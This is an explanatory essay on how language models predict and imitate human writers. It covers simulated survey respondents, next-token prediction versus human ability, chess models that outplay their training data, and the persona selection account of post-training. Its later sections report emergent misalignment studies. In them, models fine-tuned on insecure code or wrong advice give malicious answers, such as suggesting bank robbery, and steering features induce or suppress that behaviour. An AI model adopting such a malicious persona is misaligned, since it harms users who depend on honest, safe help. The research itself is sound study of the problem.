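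Newer models have not solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no model did better overall than GPT-4.1 on its most predictable setting. Centaur, a model with extra training on human behaviour, did worse. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of simulating a survey with GPT 5.4 and found that the results of both differed meaningfully from the human samples. Results also vary with the question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of European attitudes in which naming the respondent's country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large differences between questions.

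### Why the voices are too alike

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that pre-training erases differences within a group because the training loss rewards a model for producing the more likely answer. This doesn't follow from the loss alone, which is lowest when the model gives every answer, including uncommon ones, a probability that matches how often it occurs.

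The way people draw answers from a model can remove variety even if the model's probabilities are right. Most systems have a temperature setting, which divides the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes common answers more common. At 0.7, the setting that Peng and colleagues mainly used, an answer's probability rises from 70% to 77%. At 0, the model always gives its most probable answer. Wang and colleagues found that a higher temperature restored some of the variety, but not all.

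A model that gives its best guess about each person will also produce too little variety. If the available information correlates with people's answers at only 0.29, the guesses with the smallest squared error will stay close to the average, spreading only 29% as widely as the answers. To match the variety of a real population, the model would have to add variation without knowing which people it belongs to, and its answers about each person would become less accurate. This may be why the twins did best at a temperature of 0.

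Asking for a number may itself reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method, developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which the model writes its reaction in words and software converts the words into a rating. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the ratings had a realistic spread and ranked the products about 90% as reliably as people do when they answer the same survey twice.

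In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared base and post-trained models on 1,498 questions from US opinion polls. They scored how closely each model's answer probabilities matched the answers of various groups, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-3's largest base model, davinci, scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711, so it matched both groups less well but matched the liberal group better than the conservative one. It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

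A model can score higher on this measure without having learned more about people's opinions. Suppose people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that gives every answer 25% has learned nothing about these opinions, but it scores 0.83. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. The OpenAI models' scores look rather like these two cases, and ada, a far smaller base model than davinci, scored higher than davinci with every political group. The comparison is therefore better evidence that post-training narrowed the models' answers than that the base models had represented each group well.

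Post-training doesn't always have such a large effect. Santurkar and colleagues also tested models from AI21 Labs, and the post-trained version of j1-grande scored within 0.03 of the original for every political group, though the original may itself have had some post-training. The studies of digital twins can't show how much effect post-training has, because what Peng and colleagues call the "base" model is an off-the-shelf chatbot, and all four models that Wang and colleagues tested had been through post-training too.

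Wang and colleagues also found that some voices sound like an outsider's idea of the group, a problem more likely to come from pre-training. They asked people from 16 demographic groups questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America, and asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. They checked which set of answers the models' answers resembled more. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per group on this kind of question. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

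Writer inference would produce this result. People seldom state their demographic group when they write about something else, so a text containing the phrase "as a blind person" is unusual, and someone who isn't blind may well have written it. A model that learned from such texts would be right to predict an outsider's clichés. Wang and colleagues found that Black personas often came closer to real answers when the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man". Names appear beside what people write about every subject, so they are better evidence of who is writing.

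## Is predicting people harder than being one, and does it require thinking as they do?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the idea that language models are imitators that can't surpass the people they imitate (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models). He argues that the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet isn't capped at human intelligence, or even at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. He concludes that the task is harder than being a human, and that a system trained on it would probably not think as humans do. The claim that the difficulty isn't capped is well supported. Whether the task is harder than being a human depends on what "harder" means, and he doesn't give the evidence needed to show that the system would probably think differently from humans.

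### Why prediction can be harder than writing

A writer can choose any next word, but the model has to give a high probability to the word that this writer chose. Yudkowsky starts with cases where predicting the text is obviously harder than writing it. The web probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. The model sees the product first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes, which is impractical when they are hundreds of digits long.

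A page of hashes is similar. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is practically impossible to turn back into the text. Anyone can write a list of codes, each followed by its text, but predicting the texts would require breaking the function. Both examples depend on the order of the items. If the primes came before their product, the model would only need to multiply them.

Ordinary documents also report outcomes that their writers observed and the model has to guess. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a medical report. A patient becomes confused and develops tremors on the third day in hospital, and the report is about to state the patient's blood ammonia level. The doctor copies the level from the laboratory result, but the model has to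 predict it, and assigns a probability of 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal".

The next word in the report is "normal", so training slightly weakens whatever in the network made "elevated" more likely. Over many such reports, the model can lower its loss by learning which patients have high ammonia, which is part of diagnosis. It may eventually predict this better than the doctor who wrote the report could. But it can't learn to predict every result, because patients with identical notes may have different ammonia levels.

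Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts human errors to an actress who knows someone well enough to foresee his mistakes and can therefore play him convincingly, mistakes included. Her performance doesn't show that she is just as prone to them. Prediction is also harder because people may spend days on a passage, while a model must predict each token in a fixed number of steps, perhaps 200 for GPT-4.

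Yudkowsky's last example is a person who, asked to make up some words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything this person ever posted, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability of coming next. That mind could play the person very well, but it would be far more capable than the person. Yudkowsky makes clear that he isn't describing existing models.

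Based on this example, he thinks that working out exactly who is talking would be much harder than then saying "mongo". He therefore doubts that such a mind would have a powerful general ability to be any human, plus a weaker component that selects the right one. He adds that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does not do it by having a general ability to be like a handaxe and then choosing which handaxe to be.

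### Human scores at next-token prediction

The first conclusion requires only that a model with human-level ability could still lower its loss by improving. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who criticised much of the essay, agrees with this part. For example, in predicting the medical report, a model that matched the average doctor's knowledge would have a higher loss than one that knew more.

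Language models already predict the next token better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each token in passages of web text before seeing it. The participants made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 got 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

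Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to predicting fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. That could also be because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so a second experiment tested probabilities. In it, 54 people read a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a model, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Their answers gave an estimated human loss higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at stating calibrated probabilities.

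A high score on this task doesn't mean that a model is better than people at other things. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the models may have outscored people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan poorly.

### How a model can outplay the people it learned from

A model's answers can also be better than those of anyone in its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three 50-million-parameter transformers on human chess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. With a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always choose its most probable move, the first two played at about 1500. This is a large improvement for the first, since a player rated 1500 would normally score about 95% against one rated 1000. The third model did not surpass the players it was trained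 on.

Low temperature is essential to this effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each position is equally likely to come from any of the players, a perfectly trained model sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them. The quality of its moves is the average across all the players, which can't exceed that of the best player. Lowering the temperature makes the model's choice of move closer to a majority vote.

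Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position. The table shows how often a model that has exactly learned their choices would play that move.

| What the other 60% of players do | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different mistakes, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| All make the same mistake | 40% | 31% | 0% |

A model that picks the most common move among many players will choose the right one even when most of them miss it, as long as their mistakes differ. If they share a mistake, the model plays worse than the typical player.

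The results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by over 5 points in some positions, perhaps those where weak players blunder in many different ways. The games by players rated up to 1500 also had less varied moves in common positions than the two weaker sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a careless 2000-rated one. A vote among players can't find an idea that hardly any of them has. The researchers stress that removing errors this way isn't evidence of new abstract reasoning.

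A model playing at a temperature near 0 also predicts people poorly. If it treated its most likely move as certain, its loss would be very large whenever a person played something else. The better play comes from using the model's predictions in a way the loss doesn't reward.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this removal of errors and two other ways a model can outdo its sources. They simulated experts who wrote about an invented world, each knowing some facts and holding false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing got over 80% right at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

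Real misconceptions are often shared, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose ten specialists know the answer to a question and each write 20 pages about it. Another 990 people share a misconception, and one in ten of them writes a single page. Only 1% of the people know the answer, but it appears on 200 of the 299 pages. If each subject has different specialists, a model trained on all the pages could be more accurate overall than any individual, unless people who are confident but ignorant write the most.

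The last way is to combine knowledge from sources that each have only part of it. If one expert knows where a woman works and another knows which city her employer is in, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the city she works in. Abreu and colleagues argue that to do this, the model has to represent the experts' knowledge in a common form rather than store each expert's statements separately.

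Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal objected that training on human text still imposes some limit on a model's abilities. A future GPT trained only on human chess games, titotal argued, would mostly learn to model the psychology of a champion such as Magnus Carlsen, and would lose badly to Stockfish, which is built to win. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often state an outcome before describing how it came about. If game records name the winner first, a user could begin a record with "White wins" and have the model supply moves that fit.

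How much stating the result helps depends on the position. Suppose people playing White choose move A 90% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose B 10% of the time and win 80%. Among White's wins, B's share is 0.08 / 0.44, or 18%, so stating that White won raises the probability of the better move only from 10% to 18%. If A won just 1% of the time and B 50%, B's share would be 85%. The method therefore works best where White would rarely win without the better move. However, the model must have learned how likely each move is to win, and the method still favours moves that people tend to make.

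Training on results removes that dependence on human moves. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, and *If Anyone Builds It* notes that it surpassed the best human players in three days. But it did so by learning to win, and the same page says the example doesn't show that language models will become able to automate science. Developers now also reward chatbots for correct answers in post-training, so the chatbots' best results can't show what text prediction alone would have achieved.

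### What "harder than being a human" could mean

Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit objects that human brains also learn by predicting signals from their senses. Predicting those signals perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood about the observable universe, so doing that task perfectly is also beyond human ability. If we compare perfect performance at both tasks, neither is clearly harder.

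We could instead compare particular levels of performance. People can predict their senses well enough to live a human life, which GPT-4 couldn't do, but they can't predict web text as well as GPT-4 could. Each can do something the other can't, so this comparison doesn't show which task is harder.

In reply, Yudkowsky said he meant that being human is not enough to do GPT's task. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepts that claim but calls it a retreat from the essay's wording, while others think the essay meant it all along. The guessing experiments support the clarified claim. They also count against the idea that predicting text is simply harder than writing it, because GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a coherent writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has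 to weigh all the plausible ones, using clues that may have nothing to do with coherence.

How hard a task is to do perfectly is also a poor guide to what a limited learner will learn from it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated this in the comments on the essay with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would mean breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on the game might just win a third of the time, as anyone can by choosing at random.

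The word "mongo" is a case of this kind. Suppose that made-up words account for one token in ten million. If a model raised the probability it gives each one from one in a million to 20%, its loss on that token would fall by about 12, but its average loss over all text would fall by only 0.0000012. Cutting the loss on "the", which is about one English word in twenty, by 0.001 would lower the average roughly 40 times as much. A model with limited capacity will learn almost anything else before it learns to predict made-up words. Kulveit therefore thinks the example focuses attention on a godlike mind, which tells us little about real models.

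### Does a different task lead to different thinking?

Yudkowsky bases the third conclusion on GPT's task being both different from being human and harder. The reviewer who complained of a retreat points out that the task's difficulty does little to show that models think differently from humans. The difference between the tasks matters more, but it isn't enough either, because two systems can learn similar methods from different tasks.

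Kulveit argues that how a system thinks depends on its architecture, its limits and the data it predicts. These can make a model think more like a person or less like one. For example, the simplest way to predict a person's systematic error is often to reproduce the process behind it. But people's random slips are barely predictable, so a model would waste capacity trying to predict them exactly.

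A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger will write 52 − 38 = 26 and 83 − 47 = 44. Storing the pupil's answers to all of the roughly 4,000 subtractions of one two-digit number from another would take a lot of space, but a model can produce them all by running the pupil's faulty procedure. Like the actress, the model can also subtract correctly, so its mistakes in this role don't show its ability. But while it plays the role, it carries out some of the same steps as the pupil.

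The handaxe comparison is weak for the same reason. A handaxe doesn't reason, so someone who predicts how it will chip has no reasoning to copy. People often write their reasoning down, and a model can carry out the same steps. Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting it. He suggests comparing a request for the outcome of a news story with a request for a person's step-by-step thoughts about what will happen next. To the extent that the second request gets better answers, the model has learned useful reasoning steps from people, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them.

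Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that models are best seen as predictors and will probably think in very unhuman ways, and he expects copied reasoning to matter less as they approach the limits of prediction. But he argues that AI could transform the world well before then, and that the loss doesn't determine how much of AI's ability will come from copying. The test is harder to interpret now than in 2023. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, was much better at identifying Reddit users when it reasoned in writing, but post-training on rewards may have shaped that reasoning.

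In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander objects to inferring how a system thinks from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use an evolved brain to choose celibacy. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also adjusts itself during a person's life to predict what the senses will report next. A child may learn addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once the child has learned it, they just add. Alexander thinks the same is true of models. Training on next-token prediction produced their internal processes, but those processes need not consist of thoughts about tokens.

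Alexander makes this argument against people who dismiss models as mere predictors, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's inference, because if training on prediction doesn't make a system's thinking shallow, it doesn't make it alien either. Alexander does expect some differences in method, which may matter, but we would have to examine the models' internals to find them.

The same system can be a predictor, an imitator and a simulator, although the essay's title presents the first two as alternatives and its last line adds that a GPT is not a simulator either. The network is a predictor because it outputs probabilities. A program that repeatedly samples tokens from it can run a simulation in janus's sense, and the resulting text may imitate someone. None of these labels describes how the network computes its probabilities.

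### One psychology with many settings

The most serious objection to the different-thinking claim is that writers have a lot in common. Nearly all of them want things, forget things, get embarrassed and believe what they see. A model that learned this separately for each kind of writer would waste most of its capacity. If a general model of a human writer takes a billion bits, and each of a thousand kinds of writer needs a further million, a thousand separate models would take about a trillion bits. One shared model with a thousand settings would take two billion. At 2 bits per parameter, the separate models would need about 500 billion parameters and the shared model 1 billion.

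Sharing would also speed up learning, since every document by a person is evidence about the shared part. A limited network might therefore come to contain a general model of human psychology, with settings for age, mood, knowledge and so on. This is close to the arrangement Yudkowsky rejects with the handaxe, although the settings need not be easy to infer. Christiano also doubts that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" describes what GPTs do, even if much of their ability comes from copying human thought.

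Chess offers a small-scale comparison between playing well and predicting people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict human moves, each trained on players of one skill level. Maia's accuracy was lowest, at 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Stockfish and Leela, two strong chess engines, did no better than 46% at any human skill level tested, so playing well was evidently not enough to predict human moves as accurately as Maia did.

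*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes the players' skill levels as an input. Its average accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 51.4% for the best of three original Maia networks. Much of this gain comes from adjusting to the player. If we pick the most accurate of the three old networks for each skill group, the advantage shrinks to 0.8 percentage points.

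The shared network's predictions are also more consistent across skill levels. As players improve, they should become steadily more likely to find the right move. Maia-2's predictions followed this pattern in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks. The separate networks might predict that players at one level would find the right move, players at the next level up would blunder, and players at the level above that would find it.

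A shared model also makes it much easier to learn about an individual. Earlier researchers had needed 5,000 games, or about 1,000 hours of play, to improve Maia's predictions of a particular player. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needed only 20 games. They trained Maia-2 further on a varied group of players with long records. For each new player, they then left the network unchanged and adjusted only a short list of numbers that represents that player. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) similarly combines a shared set of skills with a "style vector" for each person, in chess and in the video game Rocket League.

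These results show that learning the common part once is efficient, but the researchers designed their networks to divide the work this way, so we can't conclude that an ordinary language model would do the same. Karvonen's chess model is better evidence on that point, since it learned to estimate players' skill without being given that information.

Sharing doesn't make the shared part human-like either. Chess players look ahead, imagining a move and the reply to it, but the original Maia predicts human moves without looking ahead. Adding the kind of search that makes engines strong made its predictions worse. However, engine search is unlike human calculation, and Tang and colleagues cite later work in which a different kind of search improved predictions of human moves. A network can evidently learn what many people have in common and still predict their moves by a method that no person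 uses. The objection therefore makes it less surprising that a model might learn human-like methods, but can't establish that it does.

### What would distinguish a shared psychology from an alien method?

Human-looking mistakes are weak evidence that a model thinks as people do, because different methods can fail on the same hard problems. Examining the model's intermediate steps would be more informative. If a model predicts 26 for the pupil's sum by following the pupil's procedure, researchers should be able to find the 6 from the units column inside the network before the model produces the answer. Changing that 6 to a 5 should change the answer to 25. A model that had merely associated the sum with its wrong answer would not behave this way.

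Another test would use effects that the training text doesn't describe. Researchers could measure how lack of sleep changes people's errors on a newly invented task, then have a model predict a tired person's errors. A model with something like human attention and memory, and a setting for fatigue, might get the pattern right, while one that had only learned what people write about tiredness would probably produce clichés. Researchers could also disable a component that appears to represent shared psychology, which should worsen predictions of all kinds of human writers but leave predictions of server logs mostly intact.

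Studies of reading provide some evidence on this question. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare the probability a model gives each word with the time people spend on it. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship has since reversed among more powerful models, with better prediction now going with a worse match to human readers.

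They trace the mismatch to two kinds of memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, and models retain much more of what they read. Given a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born, a model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't know the answer. In regression analyses, models predicted proper names much better than people did, and the mismatch was greater for larger models.

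Models also have near-perfect access to everything earlier in the text. When a passage repeats, a model may give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, whereas readers speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. Most readers also stumble over the sentence "The old man the boat" because they first take "the old man" as a unit, when "man" is the verb. Models' probabilities predict only mild difficulty here, perhaps because a model can consider both readings at once.

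So getting better at prediction can make a system less human-like, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Oh and Linzen attribute this to differences in resources, which fits Kulveit's emphasis on limits. In several studies, models matched human readers better when researchers gave them less training text or restricted their access to earlier words. If models predicted in a way entirely unlike ours, we would have less reason to expect weaker memory to make them more human-like.

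The reading studies measure how a model behaves as a reader, while the shared-psychology objection is about how it represents the writer, and the two can differ. A teacher may predict a pupil's mistake by following the pupil's faulty steps, but do so much faster than the pupil can work through the sum. Similarly, a model could have a far better memory than any human reader and still predict human writers by partly reproducing how they think.

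## Does later training turn many voices into one character?

Users of ChatGPT or Claude rarely see the range of voices that a base model can produce. They talk to the Assistant, whose manner stays much the same from one conversation to the next. A base model can already play this part if developers write the start of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, which the model continues with the assistant's next reply. Marks and colleagues describe an early system that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question to show the model what kind of assistant was speaking.

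Post-training makes the sample conversations unnecessary. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that the loss in this phase normally counts only the Assistant's tokens, with the user's words as context. So the markers that open the Assistant's turn become strong evidence about who speaks next.

Later training might turn many voices into one character by building a new speaker from scratch, or by picking out and adjusting a character the base model could already write. These possibilities lead to different predictions about what else changes when developers train the Assistant to do one particular thing.

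### Training examples as evidence about a character

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named the second possibility the persona selection model. On this account, pre-training teaches a language model to write as many different personas, and post-training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant. Training on an answer to a question makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question, even in ways the example doesn't show. We can therefore predict what the model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

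The arithmetic is the same as for writer inference. For each candidate character c,

new p(c) ∝ old p(c) × p(answer | question, c),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to one. Within a conversation, the evidence about the speaker comes from the text, and its effect ends with the conversation. In training, the evidence comes from the examples, and its effect stays in the parameters.

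Suppose the Assistant is almost certainly a careful helper, and developers then train the model on examples where the Assistant answers ordinary programming requests but adds a security flaw to the code. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Probability after two unasked flaws | Chance of adding the flaw if asked | Probability after two requested flaws |
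|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 97% | 2% | 4.5% | 90% | 97.3% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 30% | 21.0% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 80% | 74.5% | 95% | 1.1% |

The saboteur's probability rises from 1% to about 75%, although the examples contain only code. A saboteur would also give dangerous answers about medicine or money, so we should expect the model to behave badly on those topics too. If the user asks for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class on security, all three characters will probably supply it. The same code is then weak evidence of who wrote it, so the probabilities hardly change.

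### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues report that it disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully the way praising real bullying would.

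Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

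The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that such training does more than undo the safety training OpenAI had given the model. A language model had written the incorrect answers, so traces of a malicious style in them might also explain the effect. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores each one. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers. This model became misaligned too, even though a score conveys far less information than a written answer. In its reasoning it sometimes referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

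The update over characters predicts a more complete change than researchers observe. In the table, two examples are enough to make the saboteur the most likely character, and thousands should leave almost no doubt. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

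One reason may be that the candidates include narrower characters, such as an adviser who gives dangerous medical advice but behaves well otherwise. No number of medical examples can rule out that adviser. Another possible reason is that gradient descent changes a network in small steps and need not follow Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict view that training only updates probabilities over characters.

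Critics of their essay objected more generally that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Suppose the careless programmer starts with a probability of 20% and the saboteur with 0.1%. One flawed answer then raises the careless programmer to 78% and the saboteur to only 1%. Supporters could have cited these numbers if the trained models had remained well-meaning.

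The reply is that sabotage still became ten times as likely, and the account predicts only that it will be more likely than in the original model. The flaws in the training data also appeared for no apparent reason in the middle of routine tasks, which is hard to explain as carelessness. But the critics are right that an explanation is more convincing if someone has stated the probabilities before seeing the result.

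Some results leave less room for choosing the numbers afterwards. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance giving the number of US states as 38. Hardly anyone alive uses those names, so they are good evidence that a text is old. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies. A model can evidently learn about a character from descriptions as well as from the character's own words.

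### Characters inside the network

If later training selects a character, the network should contain a representation of that character before the training starts. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder, built from text that GPT-4o had seen in pre-training, produced 2.1 million features.

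The researchers picked out the thousand features whose activity rose most in the misaligned models. They then added each one to the internal state of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, to see whether it caused misaligned answers. The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

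Several other features in the top ten were related to sarcasm. Models trained on absurdly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, activated features for sarcasm and satire, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The first group also gave more absurd answers. This is roughly what the persona selection model predicts, since someone who is joking is more likely than someone who intends harm to give advice that nobody would follow.

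The change was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced them to 0.5%. If the first training had built a malicious character from scratch, so little data on a different subject would be less likely to remove it.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on open models from three families. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. Only a fifth of the features that the researchers selected by meaning had this effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did. Steering also reduced misaligned answers in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, where strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant cut them from 23% to under 2%.

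They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. These included many descriptions of villains, often from fan sites, and accounts of domination and abuse. Training the models to reply with these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, even after another model tidied up the text. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents gave rates of up to 10.8%, with much less incoherence.

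This may still be consistent with persona selection, even though a villain's words ought to be evidence of a villain. An assistant that replies to a request with a web page resembles a web page more than a villain, and the models' output did often look like web text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the successful training attached an existing persona to the Assistant's role. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference. They also searched an open collection similar to the models' undisclosed training data, so they can't say that these documents produced the features.

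Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler tool, persona vectors, in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how software can compute one from a short description of a trait by comparing answers that display the trait with answers that don't, much as Karvonen computed the chess model's skill vector. According to Marks and colleagues, adding the vector for a trait such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to a model's activations causes the corresponding behaviour. Prompts, examples and training data can all move a model along the same vectors, which supports the idea that training has the same kind of effect as a prompt but makes it last.

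These directions appear early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) computed such directions from a model partway through pre-training and found that they still steered the finished chatbot. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the traits showed. Most of the suppression of these traits came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

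All this evidence is biased towards selection, because an autoencoder built from pre-training text can find features that existed before post-training more easily than features that post-training created. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

### The Assistant's place among the characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the Assistant lies in relation to other characters. They had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including an editor, a gamer, a ghost and a hive mind. For each character, they averaged the model's internal state over its answers, leaving out those in which the model had not taken on the role. Then they looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

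The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the characters' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between models. The bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the consultant, the reviewer and the evaluator were at the other. When the models answered as themselves, as the Assistant, they fell almost at the professional end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme character. The Assistant lay near the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues call the line from the average character to the Assistant the "Assistant axis".

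The base version of Gemma 2 27B had nearly the same main directions as the post-trained version. The researchers had it read the post-trained model's answers rather than write its own, so the result shows that a base model distinguishes the same kinds of speaker, but not that it would play them equally well. Steering base models along the axis made them write more like helpful people, such as consultants and coaches, and less like spiritual figures. The direction that represents an AI assistant after post-training therefore evidently represented something like a "helpful professional" beforehand.

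Post-training does not remove the other voices, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. The chatbots became more willing to take on another identity completely when the researchers steered them slightly away from the Assistant, and they often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style when steered further. Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. Requests for code or practical instructions kept the models near the Assistant's end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away, sometimes far enough to produce harmful replies. Keeping the models' internal state within its normal range along the axis reduced such replies without making the models less capable.

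The axis also doesn't describe everything a model does. The main directions accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in the models' internal state during ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

### What selection leaves out

In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to complete the user's message with the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task. If the Assistant were only one character among many, its preferences should affect only its own lines. The bias is especially odd because post-training doesn't normally score predictions of the user's words.

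*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* reproduced the bias in open models. To find where it begins, the paper used Olmo 3, whose makers released copies from each stage of training. Olmo 3's post-training has two branches: Instruct, which produces a model that answers directly, and Think, which produces one that reasons at length first. The bias appeared at the DPO stage of the Instruct branch but at no stage of the Think branch. So post-training can, but doesn't have to, spread the Assistant's preferences to other voices.

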